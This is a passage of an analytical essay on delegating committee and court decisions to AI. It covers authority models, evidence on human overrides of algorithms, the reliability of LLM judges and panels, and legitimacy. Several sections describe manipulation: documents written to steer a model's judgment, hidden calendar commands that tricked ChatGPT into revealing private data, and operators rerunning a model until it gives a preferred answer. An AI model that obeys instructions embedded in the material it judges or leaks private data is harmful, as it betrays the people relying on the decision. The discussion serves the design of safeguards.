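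The best-known example is inflation. In a simple version of the model, employment rises above its normal level only when inflation, π, is higher than the rate πᵉ that people expected when they agreed their wages. The government dislikes inflation but wants employment to be k points above normal. It tries to minimise

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²,

where λ is the weight it gives to employment. If people expect no inflation, the government gains by creating some. People know this, so they expect the rate at which the government no longer wants to surprise them, which is λk. With λ = 1 and k = 2, inflation is 2 per cent, and employment is no higher than it would have been without inflation.

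In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy in which the government appoints an independent central banker who cares less about employment than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.25, inflation falls to 0.5 per cent. The disadvantage is that this banker does less to protect employment from unexpected shocks. A shock that would lower employment by 2 points lowers it by 2/(1 + λ) after the banker has responded, which is 1 point with the public's λ and 1.6 points with the banker's. Rogoff therefore concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than the public does, but not about inflation alone.

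An automated system could take the banker's role in the budget committee. Its designers can give it a stricter objective than the members have, and it will not make exceptions out of friendship with the head of the clinic. The departments can also test it on imaginary overspends before the year begins and see that it rejects them, which is not possible with a newly appointed banker.

But the system commits the members only if they cannot interfere with it, and automation alone does not stop them. If three members can override the system, they will do so when the clinic is about to close, and the departments will expect it. If they can rewrite its instructions instead, they will be tempted to do that, and the system's settings may lack the laws, fixed terms and public attention that protect a central bank's independence.

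Commitment does not always require AI. Kydland and Prescott argued for rules, and a payment system that blocks every transfer above the budget would be enough to enforce this one. A more capable system becomes useful when the rule needs exceptions for emergencies that nobody can list beforehand. The departments must then predict what the system will count as an emergency, because a threat works only if people know about it. If the system learned its standards from data, even its designers may not know exactly how strict it is.

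A useful middle course between a decision that anybody can reverse and one that nobody can is to attach a penalty to reversing it. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government can do better by keeping the power to override its central banker, with a penalty for using it. The penalty deters the government from overriding for everyday reasons but not in a serious crisis. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement for firms, called contingent delegation. A subordinate can start a project without approval, and the superior can stop it but incurs a penalty. The superior intervenes only in major cases if the penalty is greater than the gain from intervening in minor cases but smaller than the gain in major ones. A committee could create such a penalty by requiring members to explain each override in public.

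Lohmann's banker also concedes just enough in a crisis to avoid an override. An automated system would do this only if its designers had built it to anticipate what the members would tolerate, and that would make it easier for the members to pressure.

### Control and initiative

Aghion and Tirole also model how the right to decide affects what a superior and a subordinate each try to learn. A principal (such as a board) and an agent (such as a manager) can carry out at most one project. The principal makes a profit of B from its own favourite project, but only αB from the agent's favourite. The agent gets a private benefit of b from its own favourite, but only βb from the principal's. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and they are high when the two want similar things.

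Neither party knows at first which project is which. By spending effort, the principal learns this with probability E, at a cost of g_P(E), and the agent learns it with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). A party that has learned nothing accepts the other's suggestion. If the principal has formal authority, the expected payoffs are

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g_P(E)

Agent: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e).

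The principal decides when informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed agent suggests. If the agent has formal authority instead, the payoffs are

Principal: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − g_P(E)

Agent: e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g_A(e).

Suppose that B and b are both 100, that β is 0.2, and that the principal has a one-half chance of knowing the projects at no cost. The agent's cost is 50e². When the principal can overrule the agent, half of the agent's discoveries make no difference, and the agent's best choice is e = 0.5. When the agent has authority, the best choice rises to e = 0.9. The principal's expected profit is as follows:

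| Who has formal authority | α = 0.8 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 70 | 65 |
| Agent | 77 | 59 |

With α = 0.8, the principal gains by giving up the right to decide, even though the agent sometimes picks a project that the principal would have rejected. The gain comes entirely from the agent's extra effort. If the agent's effort e had stayed at 0.5, delegation would have lowered the principal's profit from 70 to 65. With α = 0.6, the principal should keep control, because the agent's choices would lower profit by more than the extra effort would raise it.

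In this model, delegation loses its main benefit when the agent is a machine, because a machine does not work harder when it has the final word. If e is the same under both arrangements and the principal's knowledge costs nothing, keeping authority raises the principal's profit by E·e·(1 − α)·B, which is never negative. This is the chance that both parties are informed, multiplied by what the principal loses when the agent gets its way. The case for giving a machine the final decision must therefore rest on something the model leaves out, such as the reviewer's own mistakes, or on the cost of the reviewer's time.

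### The people who work beside the machine

Who has the authority to decide still affects the staff who collect information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give the decision either to a human agent or to an AI. The AI's choices match the principal's wishes better, but the human has to make an effort to learn what the options are worth. When the principal needs that effort, giving the human the authority becomes more attractive, even though the AI would choose better from the same information. The principal may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt a biased AI.

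Suppose, with the earlier figures, that an AI takes over the principal's part in finding the best project. It succeeds with probability R and then recommends a project worth 100 to the principal, while a human officer suggests projects worth 80. If R is 0.5 and the AI has the final word, the officer makes little effort and the principal gets 70. If the officer has the final word and uses the AI only when stuck, the principal gets 77. The principal should therefore give the officer the final word, even though the AI is better aligned with the principal's interests.

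This advantage does not last if the AI keeps improving. With these figures, the AI should have the final word once R is above about 0.73. At R = 0.9, the principal gets about 91 if the AI decides and 82 if the officer does. Below that threshold, a better AI can leave the principal worse off. With no AI, the officer always investigates and the principal gets 80, which is more than either arrangement gives with an AI that succeeds half the time. Real officers have other reasons to work hard, including pay and professional pride, so the effect will vary a good deal between workplaces.

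The officer may also withhold information from the AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate wants a superior to be better informed only if β is greater than e. Here β is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so an officer whom the AI can overrule would rather leave it uninformed. An officer with the final word has no such reason to withhold information, because better advice helps whenever the officer has found nothing. An automated budget system that relies on departments for data could face this problem every year.

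### What an override does to accuracy

Suppose an automated system and a human reviewer each answer a series of yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a building project will finish on time. The system is right 85 per cent of the time and the reviewer 75 per cent. If the reviewer overrides the system whenever the two disagree, every final answer is the reviewer's own, and accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

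The reviewer could still help by overriding selectively. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, the two disagree in 32.5 per cent of cases, and the system is right in about two thirds of those. Overriding improves accuracy only if the reviewer can pick out cases where the system is more likely wrong than right. A reviewer who overrides in ten cases out of 100 and is right in seven of them raises accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent. With perfect selection, the pair would reach 96.25 per cent, because they would fail only when both were wrong.

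How much a human override can improve accuracy depends on how often the reviewer is right when the system is wrong. If the reviewer is wrong in all of those cases, and in another 10 per cent as well, no override can help. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, makes reviewers more likely to repeat the system's mistakes. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer who always agrees leaves accuracy at 85 per cent, the same as the system alone, and adds the cost of a salary.

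A group can do much better than one reviewer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. With five members who are each right 75 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.896.

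The committee would therefore be right about 90 per cent of the time, so letting it overrule the system would improve accuracy. A committee of three would reach only 84 per cent. Combining the system with the five members works better still. In this case the system's judgment is worth more than one member's vote but less than two, so the system decides when the members split 3–2, and the members decide when at least four of them agree. Accuracy then rises to about 93 per cent, provided the system's errors are also independent of theirs.

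Members of a real committee read the same reports and talk to one another, so their errors are correlated. Suppose that in a share c of cases all five rely on the same source and give the same answer, which is right 75 per cent of the time, and that they judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two members' errors is then c. At c = 0.32, the majority is right 85 per cent of the time, no more often than the system. At c = 0.5, it is right 82 per cent of the time, and adding members could not raise this above 87.5 per cent.

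If all five members read the system's recommendation and adopt it, their unanimous vote reflects one judgment instead of five. Members stay more independent if they write down their own answers before they see the system's.

All of this assumes that a correct answer exists. When members disagree because one wants more spent on roads and another on schools, neither the 85 per cent nor the 75 per cent figure has any meaning.

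### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In bail decisions, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These decisions offer unusually good evidence because courts can observe whether a released defendant fails to appear or commits another crime. But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York City who saw similar defendants. They trained a model on past cases and simulated what would happen if it chose whom to jail. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate. Alternatively, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The comparison was between a model and judges who worked without it, so it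 did not show what judges add when they can overrule one. In another study of New York, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain and often ignore it. A judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people. They therefore compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate how detained defendants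 would have behaved if released.

The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted when another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while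 on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

A court could improve its results by letting only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. These judges resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and experience, and the only notable difference was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would therefore need a long record of each judge's overrides and their outcomes, which a new judge would not have.

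Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, since the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

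Public pressure does not seem to correct this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. *Man and Machine* (2026), a wider review of criminal justice, describes the effect of AI aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". An accurate algorithm may therefore change little if judges remain free to ignore it.

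### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found a similar pattern among employers. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers whose employment had ended had left within 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its advice. The researchers had data on nearly 266,000 hires. About 91,000 of these were made after the firms introduced the test, by 445 managers.

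Introducing the test increased the average time that hires stayed in the job by about 25 per cent. Managers who made more exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, had hires who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with stays that were 6 to 7 per cent shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, more exceptions should have gone with longer stays.

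The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. In this group, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer, and yellows roughly 12 per cent longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work, because Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour where the firms measured it.

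The data did not include job offers, so some apparent overrides may have been cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had refused. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this was less likely. The setting also favoured the test, since the work was simple and the managers usually did not supervise the people they hired. A committee appointing a chief executive may know much more that a test would miss.

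### Experiments that combine people and AI

These studies involved algorithms that produced a score or a colour. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general pattern across many kinds of task. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations.

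The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 for tasks where people chose among fixed options. Tasks where they created something showed a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

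The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better, but the combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one group of researchers who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
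| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Compared with always following the AI, letting people override it lowered accuracy by four points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This would explain why the override works best where the institution had the least reason to use the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

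The comparison is somewhat biased against the combinations, because the standard is the higher of two measured scores, which tends to include some good luck. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

Newer evidence on generative AI supports the same conclusion. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the relevant papers, extract the results and combine them, with little human involvement. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

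Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work this way is a promising alternative to having a person check a complete decision, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. A second AI system checked more, but it could make the same mistakes as the first. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models in it are probably older than the ones an institution would use today. If newer models are better than people at more kinds of decision, more human overrides would fall into the category where the 2024 analysis found losses.

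*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants answered questions, read a language model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but all but one of the models also did "non-trivial harm". Some participants wrote that they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed reliable or expert. Others changed their answer after the model had stressed one striking detail or described a bad outcome vividly. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation before deciding whether to override a system is open to the same influences.

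People become more useful as the AI gets worse. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), researchers trained policies that could involve people selectively, and tested them with AI advice that was right about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers lowered the advice's accuracy to about 60 per cent, with no penalty for involving people, the policies drew heavily on people and were more accurate than the AI alone. An institution therefore has a reason to keep some capable reviewers even if they rarely improve on the system now, since the system may do much worse when conditions change.

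### Is the override worth keeping?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such policies overestimate what people can do. In his reading, the vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He adds that the policies also do harm, because they make governments feel safe adopting algorithms they should have questioned and let vendors and policymakers escape responsibility for the results.

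The evidence since then supports much of this, and it matters for the legal duties of oversight that many governments now impose. But a tenth of the judges improved on their algorithm, and so did the people who classified birds. So an institution has to find out whether its reviewers help rather than assume that they do.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of an override, because some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose a reviewer makes ten extra errors in 1,000 decisions, each costing $1,000, but stops one error that would have cost $50,000. Accuracy falls by almost a percentage point, but the institution is $40,000 better off. The studies of bail and hiring were not designed to measure rare disasters, so their results do little to weaken this reason for an override. It is a stronger argument for a narrow power to stop extreme or irreversible decisions than for a general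 right to second-guess the system.

If the stakes are low enough, an institution can test whether its reviewers' overrides improve outcomes. Reviewers record every override they would make, and the institution applies a random half of them, follows the system in the other cases, and compares the results. A benefits office or a large employer could gather enough cases in a few months, but a committee that adopts one budget a year would have too few and would have to decide whether to allow overrides largely on other grounds.

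## Who can steer the system's decisions

People who want a particular result can influence the system before it decides, through the material they submit, the list of options, or the system's design or settings. This influence is harder to see than overriding the decision afterward. It also becomes more valuable when a committee forbids overrides, because the other members then cannot reverse the result.

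### What members submit

Members of the budget committee submit rankings, and under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem some of them may gain by submitting false ones. If the system is a language model that also reads each department's written funding request, departments can also give it false information.

Sometimes a manipulator can change the evidence a judge relies on without submitting anything to the judge. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes a bet on territorial control in Ukraine whose outcome depended on an online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to change the result. Any judge who relied on the map, human or AI, would have reached the wrong answer. People who knew the area could have noticed the error, and so could a judge who compared several sources.

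A department can also write text meant to steer the model rather than inform it. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it has to judge as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. A clerk who sees everything the model receives could catch a blatant attempt. It is much harder to catch a submission that contains no instruction but has the length, tone or vocabulary the model tends to favor, because it looks like a well-written case. The committee could have someone restate every case in the same plain format and check whether the decision changes.

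### The options and the question

As the near-copy of budget A showed, whoever drafts the list of options can change the result without changing any ballots. A department will probably complain if its proposal is removed from the list, but nobody will notice that a compromise is missing if it was never drafted. Publishing every proposal, with a reason for each exclusion, would therefore reveal only the first kind of omission.

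The wording of the question can matter just as much. Hall describes bets on Venezuela's presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A rule based on official information would favour people who bet on Maduro, while one based on credible reporting would favour those who bet on the opposition. Whoever wrote the rule could therefore determine who got paid, no matter which judge applied it.

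Software may help people notice ambiguous wording before it causes disputes. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a later post from Hall's newsletter, describes a test on 10,000 betting contracts. A language model graded each contract for ten kinds of ambiguity, and a second model used the grades to predict disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the second model picked the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest predictors were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for the answer.

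*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* found much weaker results when it asked language models directly which contracts would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training on past disputes may explain the difference, but the grading model's training data may also have included some famous disputes.

### The designer's three questions

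Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the designer's choices into three questions: whose views count (standing), how the system identifies those views (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation).

The way a system measures people's views can change what it decides. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would also go fast, but one that followed her opinion of how people should drive would save energy. Either result could be defended as her true view.

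Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the AI. A system that tries to work out whose views should count has to consult somebody, and its designers have already decided whom. The first women to get the vote in the United States, for example, got it because men voted for it.

In the budget committee, a different answer to any one of the three questions would change the Borda winner from B to A.

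| Design choice | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all five rankings equally | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Standing: leave out member 3, who is about to retire | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Measurement: infer from past votes that members 3 and 4 rank the budgets B, A, C | 7 | 6 | 2 | A |
| Aggregation: weight members by department size (1.2 each for 1 and 2, 0.8 each for 3 and 4, 1 for 5) | 5.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | A |

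A designer who wanted A could choose any of the last three rows and give a respectable reason for it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns about this kind of manipulation, choosing a defensible option for a bad reason. Designers can also ask loaded questions or give standing only to their allies. Outsiders can hack the system or put pressure on its designers. If AI systems had standing, someone could make thousands of copies of one that held the views they favored.

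Baum counts any action as manipulation if it shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor wants. This includes teaching ethics and encouraging people to vote, so designers need a standard for separating acceptable from unacceptable influence. They cannot get that standard from society's combined values, because the manipulator is changing those values. Baum also considers giving the AI a fixed objective, such as maximising happiness, but designers could manipulate the choice of objective too. His evidence comes mostly from elections, since few AI systems of this kind exist outside research. It shows that people manipulate collective choices when they can, but not how often they would do so through an AI.

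Members who have the ballots and know the rule can check the arithmetic in the table, but they can't learn why the designer chose the rule this way. Settling all three questions before anyone submits a ranking would help, although a designer who knows the members well could still predict the winner. The system could also report the result under several reasonable designs. If the winner changed, as it does here, the members would at least know that the design had determined the winner.

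### The operator's settings

The operator chooses the model version, its standing instructions and the sources it may search. Adding one sentence to the instructions, such as "give priority to projects that finish within a year", could change the winning budget even if the departments' cases and the members' rankings stayed the same.

An operator may be able to steer a decision without changing the system's settings, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The operator could run the system several times and publish only the answer they like. If the model chose A one time in five, five runs would produce at least one A about 67 per cent of the time.

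Members would not notice any of this without a record of every run and every change. A useful check is to rerun a set of old cases after each update and see which decisions change. Somebody other than the operator should hold the records, because the people behind a system may also need watching. Officials at the agency that built Albania's Diella, for example, have been prosecuted.

### How reliable are language models as judges?

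In the Polymarket study, the most stable model gave the same answer in all three of its runs in 96 per cent of cases, and the least stable did so in 64 per cent. The models agreed with the human token holders' ruling in 71 to 90 per cent of cases. They searched the web, so different search results may explain some of the variation.

The form of the question also matters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five models choose the better of two answers, either directly or after scoring each one. On one dataset, the same model's mistakes under the two methods overlapped slightly less than the mistakes of different models did. On another dataset, they overlapped more. The researchers also randomised which answer came first, so that a model's bias towards one position would not distort the results. A committee could take a similar precaution by presenting its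 three budgets in all six possible orders.

Persuasive text can lead a model away from a correct answer even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same evidence on 1,189 bets with known outcomes. A simple majority vote was right 82.9 per cent of the time. When each model read the other two's reasoning and could revise its answer, accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent. Kota attributes the fall to confident but wrong arguments that led models to change correct answers.

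Text written to sway a model might well do more damage, although these were not the strongest models available in 2026 and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Accuracy also depended on the subject. The best voting method was right on 93 per cent of sports questions but only 58 per cent of questions about companies, and a budget dispute is probably more like the company questions.

### When many bodies use the same model

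Suppose 100 town councils each rely on their own clerk, and every clerk misreads one in ten kinds of grant application. About ten councils will then misread any given kind. If the councils all use one model with the same error rate, either all of them or none will misread it. The average number of errors is the same, but an applicant whom the model misjudges cannot get a better result from another council, and an appeal to another body that uses the model will probably fail too. Someone who finds text that manipulates one council's decision can also use it on the other 99.

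Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

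Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of that gap is justified, because good recruiters would also agree about unsuitable applicants. The paper cites an argument that applicants may benefit on average when firms agree, since those with several offers can choose among them.

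Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models built specifically to make judgments and found that both types tended to make the same errors. Two specialised models are too few to show whether this holds for others.

### One model or the median of five

A committee could ask five models for a total budget, instead of one, and adopt the median. Suppose the models output 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 million, so the median is 11 million. If a manipulator gets the two models with the lowest figures to output 100 million instead, the median rises only to 13 million. To push it higher, the manipulator has to shift a third model.

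The benefit of using a panel of five models depends on how often an attack works and whether the models share the same weaknesses. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of working on each model independently, it will shift a majority of the five only 0.9 per cent of the time. But if it works on either all the models or none, the chance is still 10 per cent. An attack that works on each model independently 60 per cent of the time would shift a majority 68 per cent of the time, so the panel would be easier to manipulate than a single model.

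Hossain and colleagues measured how closely models' ordinary errors are related. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average correlation was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges, and five models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.5. If an attack affected all five models together in 56 per cent of cases and each independently in the rest, an attack with a 10 per cent chance against one model would have about a 6 per cent chance against the panel. Deliberate attacks may spread between models more or less easily than ordinary errors do, so this is only an illustration.

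Panels also add little accuracy when their members are alike. On one dataset, a majority vote of the three models was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 92 per cent for the models alone. On another, the vote was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 71 per cent for the models alone. Stronger and weaker models shared few errors, and a mixed panel of 11 reached 71 per cent on the second dataset. A committee may therefore gain more from adding a weaker model that makes different mistakes than from adding another leading one.

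Disagreement within a panel of models can show which cases need human attention. When Kota accepted only unanimous answers given with high confidence, those answers were right 97.9 per cent of the time and covered 47 per cent of the questions. But a successful attack on a weakness that all the models share would also produce a unanimous answer.

A panel of models also doesn't help if the file that every model reads contains a false fact, or if a budget is missing from the list. It protects against a dishonest operator only if different people run the models. Taking the median works for a single number, such as a total, but the models' rankings of budgets A, B and C could form a cycle, as the members' rankings did.

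### Buterin's competing models and human juries

In September 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said that letting one AI allocate funding was a bad idea. He was responding to a demonstration that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. If an AI hands out money, he wrote, people will submit "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can (The Daily Hodl, 2025). A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. According to AMBCrypto, he also compared milder ways of gaming a model to a fraudster wearing a suit to look trustworthy.

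The objection is strongest for open grant programmes, where strangers can submit any text and try again if they fail. It is weaker for a committee of five members who know one another and would have to explain a suspicious file.

Buterin's alternative, which he calls info finance, is a market where anyone can enter a model. People can challenge the models' decisions, and a human jury checks some of them. According to ForkLog, the market is expected to produce a variety of models and reward people who build good ones. Buterin thinks the jurors should be people who use language models for help.

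An open market makes it harder to prepare an attack on one known model, but a manipulator could enter several models of their own. If each model had one vote, three entries would control a panel of five. The market therefore has to give models influence according to how well they match the jury's decisions, so the whole design depends on the jury.

Checking only some decisions also requires large penalties. Suppose a model's owner can gain 1 million by rigging one decision, and the jury checks 5 per cent of decisions at random and always detects the fraud. Cheating would be unprofitable only if the owner had to forfeit a deposit of more than 19 million when caught. Checking more decisions would reduce the deposit needed but increase the jury's work. If the jury sometimes missed the fraud, the deposit would have to be even larger.

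The jurors also need a reason to judge independently. Kleros, an online dispute service, rewards jurors who vote with the majority and takes money from those who don't. A post on Oxford Law Blogs objects that this pays people to predict one another's votes. If jurors under such a scheme all consulted the same language model, its answer would be their best guess about how the others would vote, and the human jury might repeat the model's decision. Buterin's proposal doesn't require Kleros's payment rule, but it needs a payment rule that avoids this problem.

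In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each voter a personal AI agent that learns from their past actions and votes for them, according to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post by a rival project. This would spread control among many agents, but if most of them ran on the same model, they could share its weaknesses.

### Hall's judge fixed in advance

Hall's proposal deals mainly with the operator. Whoever creates a bet chooses an exact model version, its instructions and the sources it may use, and permanently records the model version and instructions on a blockchain. Traders can inspect these choices before they put in any money. When the bet ends, the model runs as specified and its answer determines who gets paid. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets, and advises blockchain companies.

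He argues that the model needs to be predictable more than it needs to be perfect, because traders can allow for known faults. He also thinks it would be more neutral than Polymarket's current system, in which token holders can vote on disputes over their own bets. In one case, token holders reversed an initial decision that Ukraine's president had worn a suit, a question on which people had bet more than $200 million.

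Fixing the settings stops an operator from changing them after a dispute begins, but the company that hosts the model could still alter or withdraw it, even if the model's name is on record. The parties would need their own copy of the model, or cryptographic proof that the announced version had produced the answer.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the proposal works only if others can reproduce the model's decisions. The Polymarket results support this objection because even the most stable model did not always repeat its answer. Saving the search results and fixing the number of runs in advance would remove some of the variation and stop operators from picking the run they prefer.

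A fixed judge also applies a bad rule exactly as written. Hall describes a bet on when a US government shutdown would end, to be settled by the date shown on an official website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website was updated a day later, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. A model with the same rule would have reached the same result. Hall accepts that people must still decide what to do about obviously wrong answers, but whoever has that power can override the judge.

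Disclosing the exact model and instructions in advance protects traders from the operator, but it also helps anyone who wants to manipulate the judge. A department that has this information months ahead can test different versions of its case until one succeeds. Unlike traders, who can decline to bet if they dislike the arrangement, departments have to take part because they need a budget.

The committee could reduce this risk by writing the instructions before the departments submit anything and publishing only a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. It would release the instructions with the decision so that members could check them against the code. The operator could not change the instructions unnoticed and the departments could not practise on them, but nobody could object to a badly written instruction until the system had used it.

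## Legitimacy and moral responsibility

Suppose nobody can manipulate the budget committee's system and its budgets are sensible. The head of a department that loses money may still ask why she should accept a decision made by software.

A decision-maker is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to make decisions that bind people, and in the sociological sense if those people believe it has that right. A ruler with good propaganda may be legitimate only in the sociological sense. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the philosophical work about it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) connects the two senses by arguing that if people cannot tell why a system acted, even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to them, and they stop believing in the system's right to decide.

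### Decisions that people cannot follow

Algocracy means rule by algorithm. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word for any system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do, even if officials still supervise the process. An automated decider is an extreme case. His argument is:

1. A legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
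2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts this concern from David Estlund's warning about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Even if some decisions are better than others and some people are better at finding them, Estlund denies that those people should therefore rule, because a procedure must also be justifiable to people in terms they can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms create the same temptation to put better decisions ahead of this requirement. A government impressed by the speed and accuracy of algorithms may hand them one decision after another until nobody can follow how it governs.

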